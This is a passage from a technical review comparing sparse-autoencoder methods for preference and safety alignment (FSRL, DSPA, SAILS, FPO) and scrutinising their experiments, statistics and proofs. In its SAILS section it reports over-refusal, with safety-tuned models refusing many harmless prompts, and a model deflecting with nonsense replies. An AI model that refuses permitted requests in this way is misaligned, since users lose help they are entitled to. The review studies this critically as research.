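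But ornate wording is also style in the everyday sense. With the formatting features unavailable, the adapter embellished its answers through features that the classifier had not counted as style. This fits the general suspicion that preference data rewards presentation. It also shows that the paper's two categories measure this poorly, because they split what most people would call style between "style" and "not style".

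### Does the adapter stand in for ordinary training?

These results all describe the adapter, but Ferrao and colleagues want to draw a conclusion about preference training in general, and say their approach can diagnose the mechanisms of any post-training process. They reason that the adapter minimises the same loss on the same data, so the features it selects should show what that loss rewards.

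The adapter's choices also depend on its limits, since it can change only a few SAE directions at one layer, while full SimPO training can change every layer. The benchmark results showed that models with similar preference losses can behave very differently. There are evidently many ways to lower this loss, so we can't infer from the adapter's edits how another training method would do it.

The paper never compares the adapter's edits with what full SimPO training does to the same features. It already includes a fully SimPO-trained Gemma 2 2B as a baseline, so running the same SAE on that model could have shown whether its style features also became more active and its alignment features less so. A single comparison at layer 12 would miss changes in later layers, and a change in activity would not prove causation. But if the features changed in different directions in the two models, the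 claim that the adapter stands in for full training would be hard to defend.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six preference methods, including SimPO and DPO, using LoRA and versions of UltraFeedback. They then trained crosscoders, which are related to SAEs but learn one dictionary for two models at once and give each feature a separate direction in each model. If preference training doesn't change a feature, its two directions should be about equally long and point the same way.

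SimPO left most of this geometry unchanged. It also didn't help a simple linear classifier tell better responses from worse ones using the model's activations. The SimPO models still wrote well, with MT-Bench scores of 6.62 for Llama (6.33 before training), 7.33 for Qwen (7.35) and 4.59 for SmolLM (4.84). The adapter, in contrast, more than doubles the share of style features and writes text without spaces between words.

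The loss function also mattered. On Llama and Qwen, DPO rotated many of the shared features and made better and worse responses harder to separate, while SmolLM showed a different pattern. The findings from an audit of one adapter trained with SimPO on Gemma may therefore not apply to DPO or to other model families.

Sinha and colleagues did not sort features into style and alignment, so their results can't directly confirm or refute the FSRL finding. A model could keep the same feature directions and still use its style features more. They also ran no ablations. Some details of the paper are puzzling. They report SAEs with 4,096 features but discuss a feature numbered 15,132. They explain SimPO's mild effect by grouping it with methods that improve a model's own responses step by step, but SimPO, like DPO, trains on fixed preference pairs.

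### The case for a fixed dictionary

Ferrao and colleagues have a good reason to audit an adapter instead of the retrained model. Comparing a model before and after training requires features that mean the same thing in both, and an SAE trained on the original may not fit the new one. Training a second SAE doesn't help, because its features may not match the first set. Crosscoders learn both sets together, but Sinha and colleagues cite work showing that the pressure for sparsity can make features look exclusive to one model when they aren't.

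FSRL avoids this difficulty by keeping the model and the dictionary frozen. Feature 10827 has the same direction before and after training, so an auditor can set its edit to zero and know exactly what was removed. The paper's ablations would be much harder to run on a model whose weights had changed.

Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge that FSRL can't discover a concept that training creates. If preference training gave a model a new way to detect what its grader likes, FSRL would have to approximate it with existing features, and the audit would show those features instead. They propose comparing FSRL with before-and-after analysis as future work.

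No independent replication or detailed published criticism of the FSRL audit from 2026 has turned up. The most closely related work is *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a policy to choose SAE features on Gemma 2 2B and logs its intervention at each token. It reports improvements on five benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, so learned feature edits don't necessarily damage a model's abilities. It aims to find which features change the output when amplified, and it leaves open whether preference training favours style.

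## DSPA: choosing features from the prompt without training

Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment (DSPA), published in March 2026 by James Wedgwood and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, also adapts its feature edits to the input, but it uses a table of averages instead of FSRL's trained adapter. The method counts how often each feature is active in better and worse responses and groups the counts by features of the prompt. It then uses the resulting table to decide which features to turn down in new answers. The steered models still write normally. On Gemma 2 they match DPO on MT-Bench, though the DPO runs were probably weak.

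### Building the map

DSPA applies an input SAE to the prompt at an early layer and takes the features to edit from an output SAE at a later layer. This split follows Arad and colleagues' finding that early features mostly detect patterns in text and late ones mostly drive the output. The input and output layers are 7 and 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, 9 and 39 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, and 9 and 18 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The output layer for Qwen is only halfway through the model, and the team compared layers only on Gemma.

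The density of input feature i in a prompt x is the fraction of the prompt's tokens on which the feature is active. A gate g_i(x) is 1 if this density reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is a fixed percentile of the feature's densities over all training prompts, so the gate for a feature that is active on cooking words would be 1 when a prompt contains unusually many of them.

For each preference pair, Δ_j is the density of output feature j in the better response minus its density in the worse one. The map A averages these differences, counting a pair in row i only if gate i is on:

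A_ij = (1/N) Σ_k g_i(x_k) Δ_j(k)

A negative entry means that feature j is more common in the worse responses when gate i is on. The calculation uses only the model's activations on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and needs no gradients. Each SAE has about 16,000 features, so A has about 268 million entries, and the team keeps about 0.2% of them.

Under this definition, a feature that is inactive on most prompts can have a threshold of zero, which every prompt meets. Unless the code treats this case separately, the feature's gate is always on when the threshold is zero, and its row is the average over all pairs.

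### A small example

Suppose one gate is on when the user asks for instructions and another when the user asks for an opinion. The output SAE has three features: polite openings, direct explanation and hedging. The table lists four preference pairs and the map they produce.

| | Polite openings | Direct explanation | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, instructions gate on | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
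| Pair 2, opinion gate on | 0 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Pair 3, both gates on | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Pair 4, neither gate on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Map, instructions row** | −0.10 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| **Map, opinion row** | −0.05 | +0.075 | −0.15 |

The instructions row is the sum of pairs 1 and 3, divided by four. The opinion row uses pairs 2 and 3.

For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 input features with the highest density, adds up their rows, and selects the 16 output features with the lowest totals. If the toy prompt matches only the instructions gate and DSPA selects just two features, it selects the ones for polite openings and hedging.

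While the model writes, DSPA lowers each selected feature on every token where it is active:

f_j ← max(f_j − αM_t, 0)

M_t is the strength of the strongest output feature on token t, and α is 0.2. Suppose the three features have strengths of 3, 10 and 0 on some token. The step is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the feature for polite openings falls from 3 to 1. The hedging feature is inactive, so it stays at 0. The activation changes only by −2d₁, where d₁ is the direction for polite openings. Wedgwood and colleagues call this ablation, although it sets a feature to zero only if the feature was already weak.

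DSPA chooses prompt features differently when building the map and when applying it to a new prompt. When building the map, it uses a gate that responds when a feature's density is unusually high for that feature. For a new prompt, it ranks features by raw density, which favours those that are active on most tokens of almost any text. The 32 selected features may therefore change little from one prompt to the next.

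### What the theory shows

The paper justifies the map with a model of the data that makes two assumptions. The first is that on prompt x the expected difference in densities is

E[Δ | x] = cΣβ(x)

where c is a positive constant, Σ is a covariance matrix shared by better and worse responses, and β(x) is the direction of preference for that prompt. The second is that gates add up, so that β(x) = B g(x) and each gate contributes a fixed template, which is one column of B. If Σ is invertible, some β(x) satisfies the first equation whatever the data, so the second assumption does most of the work. Together they give

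Aᵀ = cΣBM

where each entry of M is the fraction of prompts on which two given gates are both on.

M mixes the estimates of gates that are on together. In the toy example, pair 1 shows that the instructions gate alone is unrelated to hedging. Its row still contains −0.075 for hedging, because half the prompts that turn it on also turn on the opinion gate. DSPA would then reduce hedging on a prompt that gives no reason to do so.

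Wedgwood and colleagues argue that each row stays fairly clean if prompt features activate roughly independently, but the toy example shows that independence isn't enough. Its two gates are exactly independent, each on for half the prompts and both on for a quarter, and their rows still mix. Clean rows require gates that are rarely on together, which is hard to arrange with 16,000 gates. Even if each were on for only 1% of prompts, an average prompt would turn on about 160, and each row would contain a large share of the overall average preference. Subtracting each gate's mean before averaging would remove the mixing between independent gates. In the toy example, this makes the instructions row exactly proportional to pair 1.

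The team tried two other corrections, one that undoes M for the active gates and one that rescales features by their variance. Neither helped, alone or combined. On a cheaper version of MT-Bench, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as judge, plain DSPA scored 2.97 on the 2B model and 3.48 on the 9B model. The corrected versions scored 2.85 to 2.86 on the 2B model and 3.17 to 3.46 on the 9B model. When the team checked the theory's assumptions directly, better and worse responses had similar variances, but the evidence that gates add up was weaker. They therefore present the theory as a rationale for the design, without claiming that real activations fit it.

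A further theorem supports choosing the 16 lowest scores. If a response's value is a weighted sum of its feature densities, and each edit lowers one density by the same amount without changing the others, the best features to lower are those with the smallest weights. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. In practice, rankings of this kind can miss good combinations. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* replaced half of the 100 top-ranked features with random ones ranked between 50 and 150, and some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original. The loss may be small, though, since on Gemma 2 2B that paper's improved selection beat a ranking based, like DSPA's, on differences in frequency by less than one percentage point on each of three tasks.

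### Results against DPO and simpler steering

All the compared models started from versions fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two assistant replies. These versions are weaker starting points than the official chat models. The DPO baseline was then trained on UltraFeedback. The dense direction came from the differences between better and worse responses. The static baseline used the same features for every prompt, and the prompting baseline put a general instruction before the request. GPT-4o judged the responses on MT-Bench, and Llama 3 70B judged those on AlpacaEval.

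The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10, followed by AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 / 17.54 | 4.39 / 21.12 | 4.12 / 13.47 |
| DSPA | 4.39 / 19.30 | 5.02 / 20.00 | 4.86 / 17.83 |
| DPO | 4.36 / 15.82 | 5.05 / 17.39 | 5.52 / 24.60 |
| Dense direction | 4.32 / 16.94 | 4.36 / 18.88 | 4.48 / 12.95 |
| Static feature set | 3.49 / 9.33 | 4.33 / 13.56 | 3.24 / 8.58 |
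| Prompting | 3.84 / 15.28 | 4.60 / 22.51 | 3.88 / 11.74 |

DSPA improves on the starting model in five of the six comparisons. The exception is AlpacaEval on the 9B model, where it scores below both the starting model and the prompt. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate near 20% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, and the 1.1-point loss to the starting model could be chance. Chance could also explain some of the 1.8-point gain on the 2B model, but the gain on Qwen is clearer.

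DSPA's tie with DPO on Gemma is limited evidence in its favour, because the DPO runs seem to have gone poorly. They lowered Gemma's AlpacaEval win rate by 1.7 points on the 2B model and 3.7 on the 9B model. Wedgwood and colleagues used standard DPO settings with a limited search and say that more tuning might help. In contrast, they chose DSPA's layers, strength and type of edit by testing the two Gemma models on MT-Bench itself, although with a different judge. On Qwen, where DPO clearly worked, DSPA trails it by 0.66 points on MT-Bench and 6.8 on AlpacaEval.

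On the 2B model, the MT-Bench gains came from roleplay, which rose from 4.05 to 6.60, and writing, which rose from 4.17 to 6.05. The other six categories fell slightly on average, and extraction (finding information in a text) dropped from 3.80 to 3.20. On the 9B model, all eight categories improved, and extraction improved the most.

DSPA did little damage on multiple-choice tests. Its MMLU scores were 0.1 to 0.6 points above the starting models', and its scores on four other tests changed by less than two points. However, FSRL's worst losses were in arithmetic and open-ended writing, and the team did not test DSPA on GSM8K. The nearest substitute is the maths category of MT-Bench, where DSPA raised the score from 2.20 to 2.40 on the 2B model and from 1.95 to 2.35 on the 9B model. These scores are too low to show much about whether steering preserves arithmetic.

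### How much does the prompt matter?

The static feature set did worse than no steering on all three models, which the paper takes as evidence that the features must depend on the prompt. But the static method used a strength of 0.5, while DSPA used 0.2, and DSPA's scores fell sharply at high strengths when it both raised and lowered features. The static set may therefore have failed because the edits were too strong.

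DSPA's edits also vary less between prompts than its design suggests. On the 9B model, the 16 lowest entries in each of the map's roughly 16,000 rows could together cover the whole dictionary, but they include only 83 features. Every feature that DSPA turned down on the first-turn MT-Bench questions was one of these 83. Different prompts therefore lead to different selections from one short list, as expected if each row mostly reflects the overall average.

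Running DSPA with the same 16 features on every prompt, and every other setting unchanged, would show how much choosing features from the prompt contributes to the score. If the score did not drop, the input SAE and the map would be unnecessary.

### Few pairs and little compute

The team repeated the comparison with 250 preference pairs and added RAHF-SCIT, a two-stage fine-tuning method that trains a model towards the activation patterns of preferred responses. The scores are again from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

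| Method, 250 pairs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSPA | 3.95 / 16.81 | 4.82 / 21.27 | 4.69 / 18.20 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 3.71 / 19.13 | 4.63 / 22.64 | 4.52 / 23.48 |
| DPO | 3.91 / 15.42 | 4.10 / 16.52 | 4.34 / 16.84 |
| Dense direction | 3.97 / 15.80 | 4.47 / 20.62 | 4.51 / 14.34 |

DSPA scores highest on MT-Bench for the two larger models, and with less data it keeps over two thirds of its full-data gain there. RAHF-SCIT scores highest on AlpacaEval for all three models, though on Gemma it lowers scores by 4 to 5 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. On the 2B model, DSPA's MT-Bench gain over the starting model shrank from 0.48 with the full data to 0.04 with 250 pairs. The paper describes DSPA as stable down to 100 pairs on this model, but the scores are stable because the gain had already nearly disappeared.

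The paper links this efficiency to a bound on estimation error. If gate i is on for N_i pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate in its row is within

√(2 log(2d/δ) / N_i)

of the true value, where d is the number of features. For 250 pairs, a gate that is always on and δ = 0.05, this is 0.33. Differences in density can only range from −1 to 1 and are usually small, so a guarantee that loose explains little. A simpler explanation is that DSPA mostly needs one average that all prompts share, and a few hundred pairs are enough for a rough estimate of it.

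That average doesn't seem specific to UltraFeedback either. The team rebuilt the map twice, using 1,000 pairs from PRISM and 1,000 from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, two datasets of human preferences. With the 2B model, the new maps scored 2.90 and 2.85 on MT-Bench, compared with 2.97 for the UltraFeedback map. With the 9B model, they scored 3.55 and 3.43, compared with 3.48.

Building a map requires three forward passes per pair: one over the prompt alone and one over the prompt with each response. For Gemma 2 9B, this took 46 minutes and 33 GB of memory on one GPU, while RAHF-SCIT took 8 hours 50 minutes and 141 GB. On Qwen, DPO took nearly 12 hours on four smaller GPUs, while DSPA took about a fifteenth of that time on one of those GPUs, or roughly a sixtieth of the total GPU time.

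These figures leave out the further training of both SAEs for each model on HH-RLHF, so DSPA is training-free only if one counts the map alone. The extra SAE training made little difference on the 2B model but clearly helped on the 9B model when DSPA turned features down. The figures also leave out running the output SAE, which DSPA must do for every token it generates, whereas a model trained with DPO runs at its original speed.

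### Why turning features down works better

DSPA can also raise the 16 features with the highest scores. Raising features alone gave poor results on both Gemma models. Lowering features alone worked best on the 2B model. On the 9B model, doing both worked better at the chosen layers but not at others, so the team used lowering alone throughout.

The theory doesn't explain this difference, because under a linear measure of value, raising good features should help as much as lowering bad ones. Wedgwood and colleagues' explanation is that a feature can't fall below zero, a value it already takes on most tokens, so lowering it keeps the activation within a familiar range. Raising has no upper limit and is repeated on every token where the feature is active. Consistent with this, when they increased α, lowering alone caused little or modest harm, while raising and lowering together made scores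 fall steeply.

The features themselves may add to the problem. The top-ranked feature to raise is labelled as responding to common function words. Such a feature would be active on a large share of tokens, and strengthening it on all of them is unlikely to improve an answer.

### What the edits concern

To see what DSPA changes, the team examined the 50 features ranked highest for lowering and the 50 ranked highest for raising. GPT-5-mini labelled each feature based on example texts, then sorted the labels into categories. The team used 50 random features from the same dictionary as a control.

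| Category | Lowered | Raised | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The discourse category covers language that manages a conversation, such as polite openings, acknowledgements, hedges and changes of topic. It also includes features for the kind of request, which GPT-5-mini had put in a separate category. Formatting belongs under structure, a category that is no more common among DSPA's features than among random ones.

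The random features are a weak control because they are not matched for frequency. The map measures differences in how often features are active, and a feature that is active on few tokens can't produce a large average difference. DSPA therefore tends to select common features. Topic features are usually rare, so some excess of discourse features over content features would appear regardless of what people preferred. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because grammatical features should be even more common and are not over-represented.

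One example shows what lowering a discourse feature may do. Asked to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, the starting model began by explaining how it "would start by briefly summarizing" the trip. The steered model introduced a draft and wrote it. At that point DSPA was lowering feature 6345, labelled as polite phrases that frame what follows. The feature it ranks highest for lowering is labelled as conversational filler and requests for clarification. DSPA may be correcting the habit of talking about a task before doing it, which models tuned on HH-RLHF have. That would fit the 2B model's large gains in roleplay and writing. However, the team chose these passages by hand and doesn't treat them as proof of what caused the change.

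The paper attributes the improvement largely to discourse and style features but doesn't test this by category. Undoing the edits to discourse features while keeping the rest would test it, much like the ablations in FSRL. The closest experiment lowered features one at a time and scored the answers on eight aspects of style, but its results are hard to interpret because the table and the text conflict. By the table's sign convention, lowering feature 6345 made answers wordier, more diplomatic and more hedged. According to the text, lowering the most-edited features made answers more concise and direct, with fewer caveats. One of the two must have the sign reversed.

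Nobody systematically checked the feature labels, and the one for feature 10776 may be wrong. This feature ranks second among those to lower, and it is labelled as questions or statements about illegal or harmful activities. If that label is right, DSPA might weaken the model's handling of dangerous requests. But in the original Gemma Scope SAE, before the team's extra training, GPT-5-mini labelled the same feature as hedging or clarification. Either the training changed the feature or at least one label is wrong. Comparing the feature's direction before and after training would help to tell which, but the paper doesn't do this. It also doesn't run a safety benchmark, which would show whether the edit affects how the model handles dangerous requests.

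DSPA mostly edits style, so part of its gain may also come from automated judges favouring that style. On Gemma, DSPA's AlpacaEval answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's, so length doesn't explain the gain there. The team did not ask people to compare the answers.

### Formatting in FSRL, conversation in DSPA

Ferrao and colleagues concluded that preference training relies on style and formatting, whereas DSPA's audit found few formatting features. The two studies used different methods in almost every respect, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

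DSPA and FSRL use different categories, and it is not known how much of their disagreement comes from the category names. FSRL's classifier had no category for discourse, so it could have counted some polite or chatty phrases as formatting, which covered tone, and some hedges as alignment, which covered evasiveness. The DSPA paper prints all 100 of its labels, so running them through FSRL's two published prompts would be an easy way to check.

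FSRL edits layer 12, in the first half of both Gemma models, while DSPA edits layers near the end. This difference might matter if formatting features are mostly in early layers. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' activations on answers with and without Markdown formatting and ranked SAE features by how consistently they responded to it. Most of the top 100 were in layers 1 to 3. However, the search covered only the first ten of 32 layers, because the SAEs reconstructed later activations poorly, so it can't show that late layers lack such features. DSPA's random sample suggests that late layers do have them, since six of its 50 features (12%) concerned structure. That is close to the 11.5% of the 9B dictionary that FSRL's classifier labelled as formatting.

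The better layer for editing may also depend on the method. FSRL reached its lowest loss at layer 12. A simple classifier using the 2B model's last-token activations picked the better response 54.75% of the time at layer 12 and 49.5% at layer 24, the layer DSPA uses. But the test used only 200 examples, too few to distinguish those figures from each other or from chance. DSPA also averages over whole responses, so it can use differences that don't appear at the last token.

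The preference data differ too. Both projects used UltraFeedback prompts, but Llama 3 wrote all the responses in FSRL's pairs, while many different models wrote those in DSPA's. Two answers from the same model probably share its conversational habits, which leaves formatting as one of the easier ways to tell them apart, whereas answers from different models also vary in manner. *What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. It applies SAEs directly to preference data, and a small number of readable features accounted for most of the signal across seven datasets. Applying this method to both versions of UltraFeedback would show whether their pairs differ as suggested here, without steering any model.

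Finally, FSRL trains its adapter to make whatever edits lower a loss on existing text, including edits that activate features the model wasn't using. DSPA counts which features are more common in better or worse responses, then adjusts only those already active. Editing a feature can effectively lower the SimPO loss even if the feature doesn't differ much between good and bad answers. Building a DSPA map at layer 12 from FSRL's pairs, with the same SAE and classifier, would remove most of the other differences and show whether the choice of method alone changes the result.

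## SAILS and FPO: using sparse features to guide weight training

SAILS and FPO, unlike FSRL and DSPA, change a model's weights and use an SAE only before or during training. The finished model runs without the SAE, but auditors no longer have a list of feature edits to read.

### Starting LoRA from safety features

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, propose SAILS (Safety Alignment via Interpretable Low-rank Subspace). A LoRA adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, and BAx is always a mixture of the columns of B. These columns are therefore the only directions in which the adapter can write. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and lets training find the directions. SAILS chooses them in advance:

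1. Run safe and unsafe responses through the model, compare each SAE feature's average strength on the two, and keep the features with the largest gaps in either direction.
2. Collect the decoder directions of these features and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Keep enough components to explain 80% of the variance.
3. Apply QR decomposition, which replaces vectors with perpendicular ones of length 1 that span the same space.
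4. Fill B with the first 16 of these vectors, multiplied by 0.1, and train the adapter as usual.

The published settings keep the top 30% of features in step 1. If that means 30% of the dictionary, it is about 4,900 features, more than the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream. That many directions probably span nearly the whole space, so PCA determines which 16 directions are kept. PCA doesn't weight features by how much they differ between safe and unsafe responses, so a feature that barely differs counts as much as one that differs greatly. Each of the 16 directions can also mix thousands of features, and no single label describes such a mixture.

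### The safety results

The team trained base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B using supervised training without preference pairs. The data were 11,532 HH-RLHF conversations in which an assistant had resisted attempts to provoke harmful replies, plus 2,883 ordinary instructions. A judge model, Kimi K2, scored replies from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 1 or 2 counted as safe.

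Two tests used unfamiliar attacks. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GCG searches for text strings that make a model comply. Capability is the average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC and BoolQ. DoRA is a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of an update separately. All columns except the last are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Safe replies, HH-RLHF (%) | Harm score, HEx-PHI | GCG success (%) | Capability | Capability, Llama |
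|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.6 | 3.95 | 34.0 | 0.411 | 0.674 |
| Safety prompt | 94.2 | 1.26 | 20.2 | 0.390 | 0.545 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.2 | 1.24 | 19.7 | 0.313 | 0.339 |
| LoRA | 92.4 | 1.54 | 20.3 | 0.350 | 0.652 |
| DoRA | 86.0 | 1.48 | 20.3 | 0.340 | 0.670 |
| SAILS | 99.6 | 1.01 | 13.1 | 0.404 | 0.670 |
| Developer's chat model | 98.2 | 1.00 | 13.0 | 0.570 | 0.685 |

SAILS reached a safety rate of 99.6% while training a reported 0.19% of the parameters. On Gemma 2 2B it scored 96.8%, compared with 87.6% for LoRA, and on Llama it scored 99.2%, compared with 92.0%. The rates in the main results are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test prompts. If so, SAILS responded safely to seven more prompts than the 9B chat model and 36 more than LoRA.

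The capability scores for Gemma are hard to believe. Guessing would average about 0.35 on these five benchmarks, and the unmodified 9B model scored barely higher, so the test probably failed to measure its capabilities. The Llama scores are more plausible, and SAILS barely reduced them. Full fine-tuning took Llama below chance, which seems to mean it damaged the model. The paper's headline result, that SAILS beats full fine-tuning by 7.4 points on Gemma 2 9B, may likewise come from a comparison with a damaged model.

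A high safety rate doesn't guarantee a sensible refusal either, because a model that answers harmful requests with nonsense can score very well on all three safety tests. When a user asked how to smuggle drugs, the SAILS model replied "Who is your favorite superhero?" and then apologised for not understanding. Wang and colleagues call such replies topic deflection.

The SAILS evaluation also didn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Such refusals were the main problem when O'Brien and colleagues strengthened refusal in Phi-3. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 19,000 safety examples, and it then refused 59.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Their own dataset has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful prompts selected to cover as many safety-related SAE features as possible and half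 harmless prompts that look dangerous. With this dataset, refusals on XSTest fell to 34.8%, while unsafe replies rose from an average of 2.0% to 4.4% across their safety tests. SAILS trained on four safety conversations for every ordinary instruction and had no set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so it may also cause needless refusals.

### Do the safety directions explain the gain?

SAILS clearly outscored LoRA on safety, but one of the paper's experiments casts doubt on the explanation for its gain. Wang and colleagues found that the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, up to layer 6, barely separate safe responses from unsafe ones, while separation is nearly complete from layer 15. Yet initialising an adapter from layer 5's features alone gave a safety rate of 95.4%, the same as layer 15, compared with 87.6% for LoRA. Most of the gain over LoRA therefore appeared even when the features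 came from a layer that barely separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

The size of the starting matrix is one alternative explanation. In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied methods that start LoRA from the main directions of the pretrained weights, and concluded that these methods work mainly by making the weight updates larger. A fixed set of sine waves, scaled to a similar size, did as well or better. SAILS starts with a nonzero B and standard LoRA with a zero one, so they differ in size as well as direction. The missing control is a run with B filled with 16 random perpendicular vectors of the same length.

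The learning rate may also affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues used the same rate for LoRA, DoRA and SAILS. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with nine variants in *Learning Rate Matters* and found that the best learning rate could differ tenfold between methods. Once they tuned it for each method, all ten performed within 1–2% of each other. They did not test safety training, and SAILS's lead is larger than 1–2%, but LoRA may perform well below its best when tested at only one learning rate.

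SAILS also seems to have had more tuning. Its safety rate on Gemma 2 2B was 96.8% at rank 16, but 92.2% at rank 8 and 92.4% at rank 32. A dictionary of 65,000 features gave 94.6%, and using every layer gave 92.4%. The main results report the same 96.8%, which suggests that the team compared settings on the test data.

Direction can still matter when training data is scarce. Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, started LoRA's input matrix A from the principal components of ordinary activations, without an SAE. Their method beat standard LoRA in 29 of 30 text-classification settings with few examples, even though its starting matrix was much smaller. The advantage was greatest when the activation had at least ten times as many dimensions as training examples, and it shrank as data became plentiful. SAILS, by contrast, used about four examples per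 dimension on Gemma 2 9B. Results for the input side of a classifier may not carry over to the output side of a chat model, but they give no reason to expect a large benefit from direction here.

### The theoretical error floor

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that SAEs are better suited to finding a safety subspace. Suppose r concepts differ between safe and unsafe responses, and let S be the r-dimensional space that their directions span. If a method returns a subspace U, its error is

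E = ‖P_U − P_S‖_F

where P_U and P_S are the matrices that project onto each subspace, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The rival method subtracts the average activation on unsafe responses from the average on safe ones. Under the paper's assumptions all other concepts cancel, so the result is one vector lying inside S. The trace of a projection matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals the dimension of its subspace, which gives

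E² = tr(P_U) + tr(P_S) − 2 tr(P_U P_S) = 1 + r − 2 = r − 1

The error is therefore √(r − 1), or about 3.87 for r = 16, however much data the method has.

The algebra is right, but the floor exists because the competing method returns only a line while S has r dimensions, not because of superposition. Averaging SAE codes and decoding their difference as a single vector would have the same floor.

Dense activations can supply more than one vector. Suppose two safety concepts have directions w₁ and w₂, and the safe and unsafe averages differ by 2w₁ + w₂ on requests about violence and by w₁ + 3w₂ on requests about fraud. These two differences span S, so the error is zero. Averaging the two categories with equal weight gives only the single vector 1.5w₁ + 2w₂, with an error of 1. Using separate differences works if other concepts cancel within each category, which is a stronger version of an assumption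 the paper already makes. PCA on activations, as Subedi and colleagues use it, also returns several directions, but they are not guaranteed to concern safety.

For the SAE method, the paper proves an upper bound:

E ≤ 2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν)

Here ν is the largest distance between a decoder direction and the true direction of its concept, and σ₀ measures how far the true directions are from overlapping. The theorem assumes most of what one would want to prove, namely that each concept has its own SAE feature with a nearly correct direction. With 16 perpendicular directions of length 1, the bound falls below 3.87 only if ν is under about 0.165, an angle of roughly 9 degrees. Nobody can check this because the true directions are unknown. The theorem's method also differs from SAILS, because it selects exactly the right features and uses their span, while SAILS keeps a large group of features and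 reduces it by PCA.

Researchers also disagree about whether a distinct safety subspace exists. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for one in five Llama and Qwen models. They projected later weight updates onto the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. Compared with projecting onto random directions, this made training more effective on both maths and harmful answers. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activations. SAILS could still work, since a good starting point need not affect only safety, but an auditor shouldn't assume that an adapter writing in "safety directions" leaves everything else unchanged.

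### How far the adapter moves

The initial value of B is known exactly, but training changes it. Wang and colleagues measured the angle between the subspaces that B spans before and after training. An angle of 0° means the subspace did not change, and 90° means the new subspace is perpendicular to the old one.

| Model | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.76° | 10.19° |
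| Gemma 2 9B | 53.67° | 13.42° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.15° | 11.04° |

The main results come from the version without the constraint. At 54°, only about a third of a trained direction's squared length remains in the starting subspace, so the original features poorly describe the 9B adapter with the 99.6% safety rate. LoRA's main directions also rotate during ordinary training, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. At low learning rates, they rotate faster under reinforcement learning than under supervised training.

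The optional constraint appears to keep B much closer to its initial value, while the safety rate on Gemma 2 2B drops only slightly, from 96.8% to 95.2%. However, every constrained angle in the table is exactly a quarter of the unconstrained one, and the same is true of the paper's second measure of distance. Separate training runs on three models would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the constrained figures need an independent check.

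The constraint is also an odd way to hold B in place. It adds this penalty to the training loss, averaged over the adapted layers:

L_sub = ‖P_orth h‖²

Here h is the model's whole activation, and P_orth removes the part of it inside the safety subspace. The penalty therefore shrinks everything the model represents outside those few directions, including grammar and topic. It doesn't include B directly. A simpler option is to freeze B and train only A, which would keep every change to the layer's output within the starting directions but might make the adapter less effective.

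### FPO: penalising changes in features

Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO) trains the model on preference pairs and uses an SAE to limit how much its features change. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced it, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The loss for one pair is

L_FPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ_ref − δ )

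The first two terms are SimPO's average log-probabilities. SimPO's fixed margin becomes γ_ref, the same difference computed with the reference model, so without δ this is DPO with a correction for length. The new term is

δ = αβ [ D(y_l) − sg(D(y_w)) ]

D(y) measures how far the features have drifted on a response:

D(y) = (1/k) Σ_i (c_i − c_i,ref)²

Here c_i is the strength of feature i averaged over the response, c_i,ref is the same quantity in the reference model, and the sum covers the k strongest features in either model. The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat D(y_w), the drift on the better response, as a constant, so training directly discourages drift only on the worse response.

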